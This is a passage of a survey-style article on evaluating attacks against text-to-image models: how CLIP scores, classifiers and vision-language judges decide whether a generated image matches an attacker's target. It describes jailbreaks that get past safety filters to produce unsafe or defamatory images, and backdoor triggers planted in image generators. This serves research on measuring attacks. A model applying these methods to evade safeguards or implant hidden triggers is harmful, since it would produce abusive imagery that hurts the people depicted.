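# Measuring whether a generated image matches its target in attacks on text-to-image models

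## Text-to-image models, adversarial prompts and image embeddings

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL·E 3, produces a picture from a written description called the prompt. Researchers who study the weaknesses of these models write adversarial prompts, which are text inputs designed to produce content that one would not expect given their wording or the model's safeguards. The target is what the attacker wants the image to show, and it may be given as an image, a category, a text description or a style. Researchers then need to decide whether the generated image matches the target. A person can judge ten images by eye, but evaluations often involve thousands, so researchers mostly use software, and the success rate they report depends on which software they chose.

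### From noise to image

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), most published attacks and defences use Stable Diffusion, largely because it is open source. Stable Diffusion has three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and can turn a latent back into an image. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A denoising network generates the image, working entirely on latents.

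During training, the developers take the latent of a real image and add random noise to it in many small steps. With $z_{t-1}$ for the latent before a step and $z_t$ for the latent after it, each step is

$$z_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; z_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\beta_t$ is a small number fixed in advance. After enough steps almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives a noisy latent, the step number and the image's caption, and has to predict the noise in the latent. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.

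Generation runs the other way. The program draws a latent of pure noise, the network predicts which part of it is noise, the program removes some of that part, and the cycle repeats until the decoder turns the cleaned latent into a picture. The prompt steers every cycle. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt ($\epsilon_{c}$) and one with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_{\varnothing}$), and the program combines them:

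$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + \alpha\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\varnothing}), \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. Multiplying it by a number above 1 makes the image match the text more closely.

A prompt such as "a dog on a beach" doesn't specify the breed, pose, light or camera angle. These depend largely on the starting noise, which is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A seed is the number that fixes this noise. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) explain in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* that the numerical form of the text and the seed together determine the image. Some sampling procedures also add a little new noise at every step, while others add none after the start. One parameter controls this in the formulas that Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) set out in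 *Responsible Diffusion*. In both cases, fixing the seed makes the result repeatable on the same software.

If a researcher changes the prompt and the seed together, nobody can tell which of them changed the image. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu therefore show images from the original and altered prompts side by side under the same seed. They also average their scores over ten images for each of 20 prompts, because a prompt can produce the target under one seed and miss it under most others.

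Some image generators are now multimodal large language models, which handle text and images in one network, rather than diffusion models. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares seven generators, five of which are multimodal large language models. Most of the measures described below need only the finished image and some statement of the target, so they apply to both kinds of generator.

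### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack aims to stop the model from producing what the prompt describes. The attacker slightly changes an ordinary prompt and succeeds if the picture shows any other subject. A targeted attack succeeds only if the picture shows the particular thing the attacker wants.

The literature uses these words inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues define a targeted attack more narrowly, as one that gets past a model's safeguards and yields malicious content such as nudity or violence. Several attacks they classify as targeted nevertheless aim at harmless objects, which the original researchers treated as forbidden in order to spare their readers. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu call an attack "targeted" when it erases one chosen element and leaves the rest alone, for example by removing the young man from a picture of a snake and a young man. Under the definitions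 above, this is a "stop producing that" attack with an added condition. Wei and colleagues also distinguish jailbreaks, which seek unsafe content, from adversarial attacks, which seek incorrect results.

Recent work covers more than unsafe content. *RT2I-Bench* (Glentis et al., 2026) contains 1,439 prompts that induce misaligned or targeted outputs and 173 that induce toxic ones. A nudity detector is no use for the larger group, so the evaluator needs a measure that works for any target.

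### Classifiers, embeddings and cosine similarity

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. ImageNet, the best-known collection of training images for this purpose, has 1,000 of them in its common version. The network computes a raw score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

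Suppose there are three classes and the raw scores are 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car". The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the category label is "dog". The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so a photograph of a teapot would also receive one of the three labels.

Before computing class scores, the network reduces the image from hundreds of thousands of pixel values to a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings similar for images with similar content, even when their pixels have little in common. Embeddings are useful for matching because they can be used to compare any two images without a list of classes.

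The usual way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The target image has the embedding (3, 4) and a generated image has the embedding (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each embedding has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For a generated image at (4, −3), the top of the fraction is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the angle is a right angle. An image at (6, 8) has a similarity of 1 to the target, although its embedding is twice as long, because only direction counts. The lowest possible similarity is −1, for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

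How well cosine similarity measures a match depends on the network that made the embeddings. If the network gives images of two different dog breeds similar embeddings, their cosine similarity is high, which is appropriate when the attacker wants any dog but not when the attacker wants a particular one.

### CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) produces embeddings of images and sentences that can be compared with each other. Embeddings from two unrelated networks cannot be compared this way, because their numbers mean different things. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that output lists of the same length, and its developers trained the two together on images and their captions. OpenAI released the first version in 2021.

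Training proceeds in batches. Take $N$ images with their $N$ captions, and compute the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, $N^2$ values in all. Only $N$ of these belong to true pairs. For image $i$, with image embedding $u_i$ and caption embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the quantity that training makes small is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau}}$$

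where $\tau$ is a small positive number, the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for the image out of the batch. The same calculation runs with the roles exchanged, picking the right image for each caption, and training lowers the average of both. True pairs move together and false pairs move apart. Depending on the version of CLIP, the training data run from hundreds of millions of pairs to billions; Zhang and colleagues give two billion.

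This kind of training rewards a correct ranking and does not require true pairs to reach a similarity near 1. With $\tau$ = 0.01, if an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its true caption and 0.20 with the only other caption, the true caption already gets a probability above 0.9999. This helps explain why CLIP similarities between a picture and an accurate description look so low. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.288 between unaltered prompts and the images generated from them, and treats this value as an upper bound for its attack.

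In the shared space, the same formula can measure how similar two images are, how well an image matches a text (the CLIP score), and how far a changed prompt has moved from the original. The space can also be used to classify images without further training, by writing each class as a short caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the caption closest to the image.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion also use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt. Zhuang and colleagues exploit this by searching for five characters that, when added to the prompt, move its text embedding away from the original. They do this without running the image generator. A measure of the attack's success that uses CLIP may therefore share a component with the system under attack.

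### The measures in use

Research on adversarial inputs began with classifiers, where checking the result is easy. The attacker alters a picture of a dog, the classifier outputs "cat", and comparing the labels shows whether the attack worked. A text-to-image model has no fixed set of answers. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and very many different images would satisfy the target "a dog". Many others are doubtful, such as a wolf, a bronze statue of a dog, or a tail behind a sofa. The evaluator first has to decide which of these count, and then needs a measure that scores an image against the target, usually with a threshold for counting the image as a match.

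In their survey of attacks published up to the middle of 2024, Zhang and colleagues name "two common metrics" for whether the images match the attacker's intent: classification accuracy, for which they cite five works, and the CLIP score, for which they cite three. The sample is small and hand-picked, but these two metrics cover all of it.

Classification accuracy runs every generated image through a classifier. In a targeted attack it is the share of images that receive the target's category label; in an untargeted attack it is the share that receive any label other than the original one. The CLIP score, as the survey defines it, is an average over the $N$ generated images $y_i$:

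$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(y_i),\, E_{\text{txt}}(x)\big)$$

Here $E_{\text{img}}$ and $E_{\text{txt}}$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The attacker wants a high value in a targeted attack, where $x$ describes the target, and a low value in an untargeted attack, where $x$ is the original prompt.

Unlike classification accuracy, an average cosine similarity is not a success rate. In the untargeted experiment of Zhuang and colleagues, the average CLIP score was 0.277 with no attack, 0.271 with five random characters, and 0.203 with the five characters found by their best search method. The attack lowered the score much more than random characters did, but the average doesn't show how many of the 200 images lost their subject altogether and how many lost only part of it.

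The survey also lists measures of attacks such as the share of prompts that pass a filter and the number of characters changed. These describe the prompt rather than what the image shows.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compiled a new list for attacks on text-to-image models. The closest is *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), which covers text, vision and vision-language models. Every paper it catalogues reports an attack success rate, but some define success by keywords, some by a classifier, and some by a judge model such as GPT-4.

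The older measures are still in use. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection* reports both the CLIP score and image similarity, and *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) rates a model's robustness by how little the CLIP score changes, proportionally, when the prompt is perturbed. The newer measure is the vision-language judge, a model that takes an image and a question and answers whether, or how far, the image matches. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives two success rates, one from a classifier and one from a multimodal language model. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), on hidden triggers planted in image generators, asks a visual question-answering model a yes-or-no question about the target object, uses a specially trained classifier for artistic styles, and adds the CLIP score for general agreement with the text. *On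 the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls such judges "a dominant paradigm" for assessing image quality and safety. These attack papers do not go that far, since they mostly add a judge to the older measures.

In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 publicly shared image generators under three attacks. They argue that success rates based only on an unsafe-content detector substantially overstate the practical risk, because images can drift from the intended meaning (semantic drift) or contain visual artefacts. They therefore count an image as a success only if it is unsafe, keeps the intended meaning and looks plausible.

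## What counts as a match

Any two images differ somewhere, so an evaluator defines a match by choosing which differences from the target to ignore. For the target "a dog", the evaluator will normally ignore breed, pose and background. If the target is a particular photograph, the evaluator may ignore only a little noise.

Image search researchers faced this choice before today's text-to-image models existed. *Contextual Visual Similarity* (2016) discusses a picture of a black dog and a picture of a black horse. Both animals are black, furry and four-legged, and each of these traits is a good reason to call the pictures similar. The paper proposes asking the user for two more pictures, one that resembles the first in the intended sense and one that doesn't, and reweighting the image features to fit those examples. If the similar picture shows a black horse and the dissimilar one a white dog,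 colour will count for more than species.

Ranking images by a single similarity score means choosing which features matter most. Suppose the target shows a black dog in a forest, and the model produces a white dog on a beach and a black horse in a forest. The first image is closer to the target if the animal matters more, and the second is closer if the scene does. For this reason, Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos (2016), in *Conditional Similarity Networks*, argue that one embedding space cannot hold contradictory notions of similarity. Their network keeps different notions in different parts of the embedding and uses masks to select the relevant part. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CLAY*, get a similar effect without further training by adjusting the embeddings of an existing vision-language model to a condition written in words, such as species, location, action or colour.

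The choice can be written as a rule. Let $x$ be the generated image, $T$ the target, and $A$ the set of aspects that matter. For each aspect $a$, let $d_a$ be the size of the difference and $t_a$ the largest difference the evaluator will accept. Then

$$x \text{ matches } T \quad\text{if}\quad d_a(x, T) \le t_a \ \text{ for every } a \in A$$

and differences in any aspect outside $A$ have no effect. Two evaluators can score the same images with the same tools and report different success rates because they put different aspects in $A$. Few papers on attacks write this set down. Readers usually have to infer it from the measure.

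### Kinds of target

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the targets of backdoor attacks into five kinds. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with the model so that a hidden trigger in the input makes it generate the target. An adversarial prompt doesn't change the model, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the image matches the target.

A fixed image is the strictest target because the attacker wants one particular picture and every visible difference counts. Mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values, measures how far the generated image is from the target. Lin and colleagues used a picture of a cat as the target, so even a flawless photograph of a different cat would not have counted as a match. They found errors from 0.0010 to 0.0950 across five attacks.

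In an image-patch attack, the attacker wants a fixed pattern to appear over an otherwise ordinary picture, either in one part or faintly across the whole. The pattern has to match in detail, while the rest of the picture only has to follow the prompt. The patch's position may or may not matter. The attacks that Lin and colleagues tested place it in a set corner, but they had GPT-4o judge only whether the patch appears.

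When an attack aims to add an object, the image must show that object along with everything the prompt asked for. Lin and colleagues propose this kind of target and give two examples, in which a prompt about a dog produces either a dog and a zebra or three dogs. The number matters in the second example, so an image of two dogs would be a failure.

A replaced object takes the place of something in the prompt. In the test case, a cat replaces a dog. Any cat counts, whereas the fixed-image target allowed only the particular cat it showed. The judge checks whether the image contains a cat, then checks the rest of the scene, leaving out the dog and everything the prompt says about it. It doesn't check whether the dog is gone, so an image with both animals counts as a success, which is looser than the word "replaced" suggests. For a prompt about three black dogs running on a beach, the judge would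 check only for a cat and a beach, so an image of one white cat asleep on the sand would get full marks.

An added style should change how the whole image looks but not what it contains. When the target is "black and white photo", the judge checks whether the image is a black and white photo, then checks for the objects in the prompt, ignoring descriptions of style. Lin and colleagues give the judge a worked example with a prompt about three black dogs running on a beach. The questions in the example cover the dogs, their number and the beach. They omit the colour because it is part of the style, and they also omit the running, although it is unrelated to style.

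### The forest example

Results are hardest to classify when the attack tries to replace one object with another. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, built pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, such as "a backpack in a forest" and "a cabin in a forest". For each pair, they tried to make Stable Diffusion draw the second sentence from a prompt that began with the first. In this example, some pictures showed a cabin and some a backpack, but others showed people in a forest, or a cabin and a backpack together.

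Their rule scores each picture +1 if it matches the target sentence, −1 if it matches the original sentence, and 0 otherwise. Only +1 counts as a success.

| Picture | Fits "a cabin in a forest" | Fits "a backpack in a forest" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cabin in a forest | Yes | No | +1 |
| A backpack in a forest | No | Yes | −1 |
| People in a forest | No | No | 0 |
| A cabin and a backpack in a forest | Yes | Yes | 0 |

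An evaluator who checks only for a cabin will count the last picture as a success, and one who checks only that the backpack is gone will count the picture of people. The first check suits an attack meant to add an object, and the second suits an untargeted attack, but neither tests whether one object replaced the other.

A yes-or-no score loses information even when it measures the right thing, which is whether the swap worked. Suppose two attacks try to replace a backpack with a cabin, and each produces ten pictures, four of them showing a cabin alone. The other six show backpacks for the first attack and people for the second. Both attacks have a success rate of 40%, but the first left the model's behaviour unchanged in six cases, while the second removed the backpack every time and failed to produce the cabin in six. Shahgir and colleagues merge −1 and 0 when they compute success rates,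 so those rates can't distinguish such attacks. They kept the three outcomes separate when comparing software's judgements with those of people, who could tick one sentence, both or neither.

The value 0 also combines two very different results, since the target is missing from the picture of people but present in the picture with both objects. The two questions in the table already separate all four cases, so reporting four outcomes would take no extra work.

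The wording of the rule also affects what counts as a match. Shahgir and colleagues call an adversarial prompt successful if the target text is a suitable caption for most of its pictures, such as three out of five. "A cabin in a forest" is a true caption for the picture with a cabin and a backpack, because a caption may leave things out. That picture fails only because Shahgir and colleagues also check the original sentence.

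Checking both sentences works only if they describe visibly different things. The study therefore excludes pairs such as "a person in a park" and "a man in a park", because a picture of a man in a park fits both. Some bad pairs remained in the larger of its two datasets, which software assembled from existing captions. One paired a herd of zebras with images of zebras. Nearly any picture of zebras fits both sentences, so the rule returns 0 and the attack cannot succeed. The overall success rate was 18.9% on that dataset and 26.4% on the 100 pairs the researchers wrote by hand. Bad pairs may explain part of the gap, but the model was also worse at drawing the larger dataset's targets when prompted for them directly.

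An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on which aspects of the image the evaluator checks. Attempts to turn a red car on a city road into a blue one all failed, but an evaluator who checked only for a car would have counted them all as successes.

### Preservation

Preservation is the requirement that the rest of the scene stay as the prompt asked. In the forest example the target sentence includes the forest, so one comparison with that sentence covers both the new object and its surroundings. Lin and colleagues score the two separately. Their preservation success rate comes from a list of everything in the prompt apart from the target and whatever it replaces. GPT-4o turns each item into a yes-or-no question about the image, and the score is the share of questions with the answer yes:

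$$\text{preservation} = \frac{\text{number of "yes" answers}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

If an attack replaces the cat in a prompt about a young man holding a cat on the street, the questions are whether the image contains a man, a young man and a street. If the image shows an old man on a street, the answers are yes, no and yes, so the score is 2/3.

Lin and colleagues leave the score out when the target is a fixed image, because there is nothing to preserve. When the attack replaces an object, the score changes the assessment considerably. They ran five published attacks meant to turn a dog into a cat and had GPT-4o judge the results. The last column gives the share of requested details that appeared when the prompt contained no trigger.

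| Attack | Images with a cat | Preservation | Details present without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.80% | 5.50% | 83.41% |
| PaaS, textual inversion version | 88.70% | 30.34% | 84.27% |
| EvilEdit | 61.10% | 85.25% | 83.01% |
| PaaS, DreamBooth version | 51.30% | 60.22% | 70.87% |
| BadT2I | 40.30% | 82.19% | 83.94% |

RickRolling produces a cat almost every time but loses nearly everything else in the user's scene. This is expected because it ties the trigger to a complete description of its own, so the user's scene has little influence on the image. It is therefore the worst of the five attacks when the attacker wants to change only the animal in the user's scene, even though it scores best in the first column.

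The last column is a reference point for the preservation scores. Even without the trigger, a tampered model leaves out some requested details, and for four of the five attacks it includes about 83 or 84% of them. The two columns use slightly different questions, since those for the last column also cover the dog, but EvilEdit's 85.25% is probably close to the most we can expect from this model.

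High preservation means little unless the target also appears at a high rate, because an attack that did nothing would preserve the scene. The averages also cover all images, so EvilEdit's intact scenes may come disproportionately from the 39% of images with no cat. An evaluator needs the share of images that contain both the cat and the whole scene, which two separate averages don't provide.

Adding a style conflicts less with the original content. For the black-and-white target, one attack reached the style in 91.30% of images with preservation at 90.68%, and the other reached it in 96.30% with preservation at 65.92%. Lin and colleagues suggest that such targets are easier because nothing in the scene has to be removed.

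The score also depends on how the evaluator splits the prompt into questions. If the picture in the earlier example shows no man at all, the answers for "man" and "young man" are both no, so the image loses two thirds of the score for one missing person. *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this double penalty in one of its scores by first checking whether each object is present and asking about its attributes only if it is. With a man and a street as the two objects, an image with no man loses half of the score.

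All these scores compare the picture with the words of the prompt. A stricter test would compare it with the picture that the same seed gives without the attack, as Zhuang, Zhang and Liu do by eye. In the cabin example, the picture would then need to show the same trees rather than just any forest. That is reasonable if the claim is that the attack changes one object and nothing else.

### Passing a filter, matching and harm

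Papers on unsafe content often use "attack success" for three different things: the prompt gets past the system's safeguards, the image matches the target, or the image is harmful. An image matches when it shows the target, and it is harmful when its content breaks a stated policy or could hurt someone. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate conditions and requires all three, with one threshold for similarity to the target and another for harm.

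Getting past the filters, matching the target and producing a harmful image can each occur without the other two. A vague prompt that hints at violence may pass a text filter, but the model then draws a quiet street, which is harmless and doesn't match the target. A match occurs alone if the target is a harmless marble statue and the model draws it correctly, but a filter on finished images misclassifies it as nudity and withholds it. Harm occurs alone if the attacker wants a cabin but the model draws a bloody scene, which the image filter blocks. Users never see a withheld image, but an evaluator with access to the model can still score it.

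Success rules often leave out one of the three. *Beyond Visual Safety* (2026) counts a success when the model returns an image and the judges find it prohibited, so a prohibited image of something other than the target would also count. The same study points out that some models produce certain kinds of prohibited image from plain requests, and that earlier work inflated its success rates by including them. The harm in those cases is real, but the adversarial prompt did not cause it.

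Reporting three rates separately is better than reporting one, but it doesn't show how often all three conditions hold together. Suppose 80% of attempts pass the filter, 80% match the target and 80% are harmful. If the same 20% of attempts fail all three conditions, the other 80% meet them all, but if no attempt fails more than one condition, only 40% do. To find the actual rate, an evaluator has to check all three conditions on each attempt.

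Fu and colleagues provide the clearest data on how far the three can diverge. They study identity-preserving models, which take a photograph of a face and generate new portraits of the same person. They ran several sets of prompts through five text filters, then gave the prompts that passed to eight image generators, five of them identity-preserving. I2P is a standard collection of prompts for testing unsafe output, SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion are sets from earlier attacks, and Misbinding Prompt is their own set. The alignment column averages two measures of how well the image fits the prompt. The safety column averages the verdicts of five judges, where 1 means fully safe.

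| Prompt set | Prompts passing all five filters | Alignment with the prompt | Safety of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 35.28% | 0.7082 | 0.8125 |
| SneakyPrompt | 4.42% | 0.6454 | 0.7774 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.40% | 0.6161 | 0.7434 |
| Misbinding Prompt | 40.56% | 0.7977 | 0.6951 |

I2P prompts pass the filters eight times as often as prompts from either of the earlier attack sets, yet they produce the safest images in the table. A high pass rate is therefore not evidence that an image is dangerous. Fu and colleagues attribute both results to "low semantic potency", meaning that the prompts contain little harmful content for a filter to detect or the model to draw. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the collections differ in subject matter as well as in strength.

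The safety column covers only prompts that passed the filter, so it is misleading on its own. If the scores are shares of safe images, about 26% of the MMA-Diffusion images were unsafe, compared with 19% for I2P. Multiplying by the pass rates gives roughly one unsafe image per 100 prompts tried for MMA-Diffusion and between six and seven for I2P. Which set has the higher rate of unsafe images therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts all prompts or only those that passed the filter.

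None of these columns measures whether the picture matches its target. The alignment score compares the picture with the prompt as typed, not with a separate statement of the target. An ordinary prompt states the target, but the wording of an adversarial prompt differs from it, so a picture that misses the target can still score well, and one that shows it can score badly.

Fu and colleagues also combine alignment and safety into a single number, the Attribute Binding Safety Score:

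$$\text{score} = \text{alignment} \times \text{safety}^{2}$$

The score was designed to rate models, with a high value meaning faithful and safe images, and a low value is read as a sign of a strong attack. But a score of 0.2 can come either from an image that follows the prompt and is partly unsafe (alignment 0.8, safety 0.5) or from a harmless image of the wrong thing (alignment 0.2, perfect safety). An attack that only made the model draw nonsense would therefore score near zero and appear very strong.

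### Hard cases

Suppose the target is "a cabin in a forest" and the model draws a cabin on a beach. This is a match if the attacker only wanted a cabin, but not if the forest mattered too. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) uses a conditional measure, which compares images under a condition given in words, such as the type of main subject, the background scene or the artistic medium. The beach cabin should score high on main subject and low on background scene, but the evaluator still has to decide which score determines a match.

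If the target is one specific cabin, a match has to show that same cabin. *Are These the Same Apple?* (2023) measures whether two images show the same individual object, based on properties of the object itself. By this definition, the target cabin still matches if the generated image places it on a beach instead of in the forest. A different cabin in the right forest fails, even though it would match under a category label such as "cabin".

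Now suppose the model draws the cabin in the forest as a watercolour. The sentence mentions no style, so a text target gives no reason to reject it. If the target is a photograph, the evaluator has to say which of its features to ignore, because it has a style, a time of day and a camera angle whether or not the attacker cares about them. The attacker's purpose can settle whether style matters. Someone who wants to pass the picture off as news, for example, needs it to look like a photograph.

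Sometimes the attacker's target is an idea rather than an object. In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) point out that people see a likeness between pictures that share a relation, such as change over time, even when the things pictured differ. A series showing a banana ripening resembles a series showing a candle burning down. Standard measures, including CLIP, measure similarity by shared colour, shape and class, so they would score this pair low. An evaluator with such a target has to describe the relation in words and ask directly whether the image shows it.

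The hardest case is a lookalike, where the target is a particular person and the generated image shows someone who resembles them. Whether two photographs show the same object is a question of fact, because each was taken of a real object. A generated face belongs to no real person, so it can match only by resembling the target enough that viewers take it for them. How much resemblance is enough depends on the viewers, because the target's family may not be fooled by a face that strangers would accept.

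Fu and colleagues also note that in defamation, blackmail or fraud, a more faithful likeness makes the deception more convincing and may do the victim more damage. An unsafe picture of an unrecognisable face may still be harmful, but not in the way the attacker intended. Fu and colleagues measure whether the image fits the prompt and whether it is safe, but they don't compare the generated face with the reference photograph.

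## Matching by category label

A category such as "dog" is the easiest target to check automatically. The evaluator runs the generated image through a classifier and counts a match if the target class ranks first. With $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the classifier assigns to class $k$ for image $x$, and $c$ for the target class, the rule is

$$x \text{ matches } c \quad\text{if}\quad \arg\max_k\, p_k(x) = c$$

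A class can rank first without having a high probability. Among 1,000 classes, "dog" can rank first with a probability of 0.1 if every other class has a lower one.

### Fixed lists and chosen labels

Some classifiers have a fixed list of classes. The standard ResNet18, a small image classifier, chooses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its last layer computes one score per class, so an evaluator who wants another class has to retrain at least that layer.

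CLIP can classify images using any list of labels. The evaluator writes each label as a caption, and the image gets the label whose caption CLIP scores as most similar to it. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training examples for the labels.

The choice of competing labels can determine whether an attack counts as successful. Suppose an image of a wolf has a similarity of 0.26 with "a photo of a dog", 0.17 with "a photo of a car" and 0.29 with "a photo of a wolf". If the list contains only the dog and car labels, the image is labelled "dog" and an attack aimed at dogs counts as a success. If the evaluator adds the wolf label, the same attack counts as a failure because "wolf" has the highest similarity.

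Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used only two labels at a time. They planted hidden triggers with personalization methods, which teach a model a new object from a few photographs, so that a prompt mentioning a car, for instance, would produce a dog. For each success rate, they generated 100 images and used CLIP to classify each one as either the class in the trigger or the class of the planted object. The rates were 0.99 or 1.00 with one personalization method and between 0.44 and 1.00 with the other. An image that showed neither class, such as a picture of a tree, would still have received one of the two labels. But when only one of the six training images showed the dog, the rates were between 0.00 and 0.02, so CLIP wasn't labeling images "dog" by default.

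At the other extreme, *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its untargeted attack changes the words around an object's name and succeeds if CLIP no longer ranks that object first. The attack succeeded for 91.1% of the classes with short prompts and 81.2% with long ones, compared with 79.2% and 41.4% for random changes.

In an untargeted attack, the classifier's mistakes count as successes. Let $t$ be the share of images that have really lost their subject and $e$ the share of intact images that the classifier mislabels. If it never assigns the original label to an image that has lost its subject, the measured rate is

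$$m = t + (1 - t)\,e$$

With $e$ = 0.2, an attack that does nothing has a measured success rate of 20%, and one that works on half the images scores 60%. In a targeted attack, the measured rate is too low when the classifier fails to recognise the target. If the classifier misses 20% of the images that show the target and never gives the target label to others, an attack that works on half the images scores 40%.

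Du and colleagues give no success rate for unaltered prompts, so readers can't subtract CLIP's own mistakes from the 91.1%. The comparison with random changes is safer because those mistakes raise both figures. If the mistake rate $e$ is the same for both, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by $1 - e$, which somewhat understates the attack's advantage. Huang and colleagues ran the unmodified model, and CLIP's label agreed with the prompt for 94 to 100% of the images in each of seven classes.

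An evaluator can also train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each target. *Tuning Just Enough* does this for objects and styles by fine-tuning CLIP. It trains each object classifier on photographs that contain the object, and each style classifier on pairs of generated images, one with the style in its prompt and one without. Success rates for the object targets on Stable Diffusion 3 were 99 to 100%, and the paper lists 0% for the untampered model. For whole scenes and actions such as "holding", it instead asks a visual question-answering model yes-or-no questions.

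### Two criteria for success

Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, looked for prompts of four tokens (words or pieces of words) that would make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a chosen ImageNet class. They generated five images for every candidate prompt and scored them with ResNet18, which therefore both guided the search and judged its result. The score, called the loss, is the average over the five images $x_i$ of the negative log probability of the target class:

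$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log p_c(x_i)$$

A lower loss is better. If the target class has a probability of 0.5 in every image, the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.05 it is about 3.

A prompt meets the first criterion for success if the target is the most probable class in a majority of the five images. It meets the second if its loss is lower than the loss of two plain prompts: the class name alone, and "a picture of a" followed by the class name.

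A prompt can meet either criterion without meeting the other. Suppose ResNet18 gives the target class a probability of 0.02 in images from the plain prompts and 0.10 in images from the prompt found by the search. The found prompt meets the second criterion, but another class may still rank first in every image. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 for the plain prompts and 0.90 for the found prompt, the found prompt meets the first criterion but not the second.

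Maus and colleagues compared two search methods, TuRBO and Square Attack. TuRBO builds a statistical model of how the loss depends on the prompt and uses it to choose which prompt to try next. Square Attack changes part of the prompt at random and keeps the change if it improves the loss. In the first task, both methods could use any token.

| Search method | Target classes | First criterion | Second criterion | Both |
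|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuRBO | 400 ordinary | 18.5% | 36.8% | 10.5% |
| TuRBO | 150 broader | 42.0% | 61.3% | 36.0% |
| Square Attack | 400 ordinary | 1.5% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Square Attack | 150 broader | 12.7% | 23.3% | 7.3% |

For the ordinary classes, TuRBO met the first criterion in 74 cases, the second in 147 and both in 42. In 32 cases, most of the images had the right label but the prompt was no better than naming the object. In another 105, the prompt beat the plain ones although most of its images did not have the right label. The success rate is therefore 18.5% by the first criterion, 36.8% by the second and 10.5% if both are required.

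The 18.5% rate is low for a search that could use the target's own name. Part of the reason may be ResNet18's labeling rather than the search. If Stable Diffusion draws timber wolves that ResNet18 usually labels as white wolves, even an ideal prompt will fail the first criterion. Applying this criterion to the plain prompts would test this explanation, but Maus and colleagues don't report how often those prompts meet it.

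### Coarse and fine labels

The broader classes come from higher levels of ImageNet's hierarchy. "Wolf", for example, covers timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf and coyote. Suppose ResNet18 labels five images as timber wolf, white wolf, timber wolf, coyote and white wolf. Only two of the five match the target "timber wolf", so the prompt fails, but all five would match the target "wolf".

With TuRBO as the search method in both cases, the success rate by the first criterion was 18.5% for the 400 ordinary classes and 42.0% for the 150 broader ones. Maus and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier task, since the search no longer has to separate closely related classes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the two sets contain different classes and the search had a different goal in each. A cleaner test would score the same images twice, once with the fine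 label and once with the coarse one. The coarse rate could not be lower, because any image that counts as a timber wolf also counts as a wolf.

There is also more than one way to score a broad class. Maus and colleagues take the highest probability among its members rather than the sum. Consider an image with these probabilities:

| Class | Probability |
|---|---|
| Husky | 0.35 |
| Timber wolf | 0.30 |
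| White wolf | 0.25 |
| Red wolf | 0.05 |
| Coyote | 0.05 |

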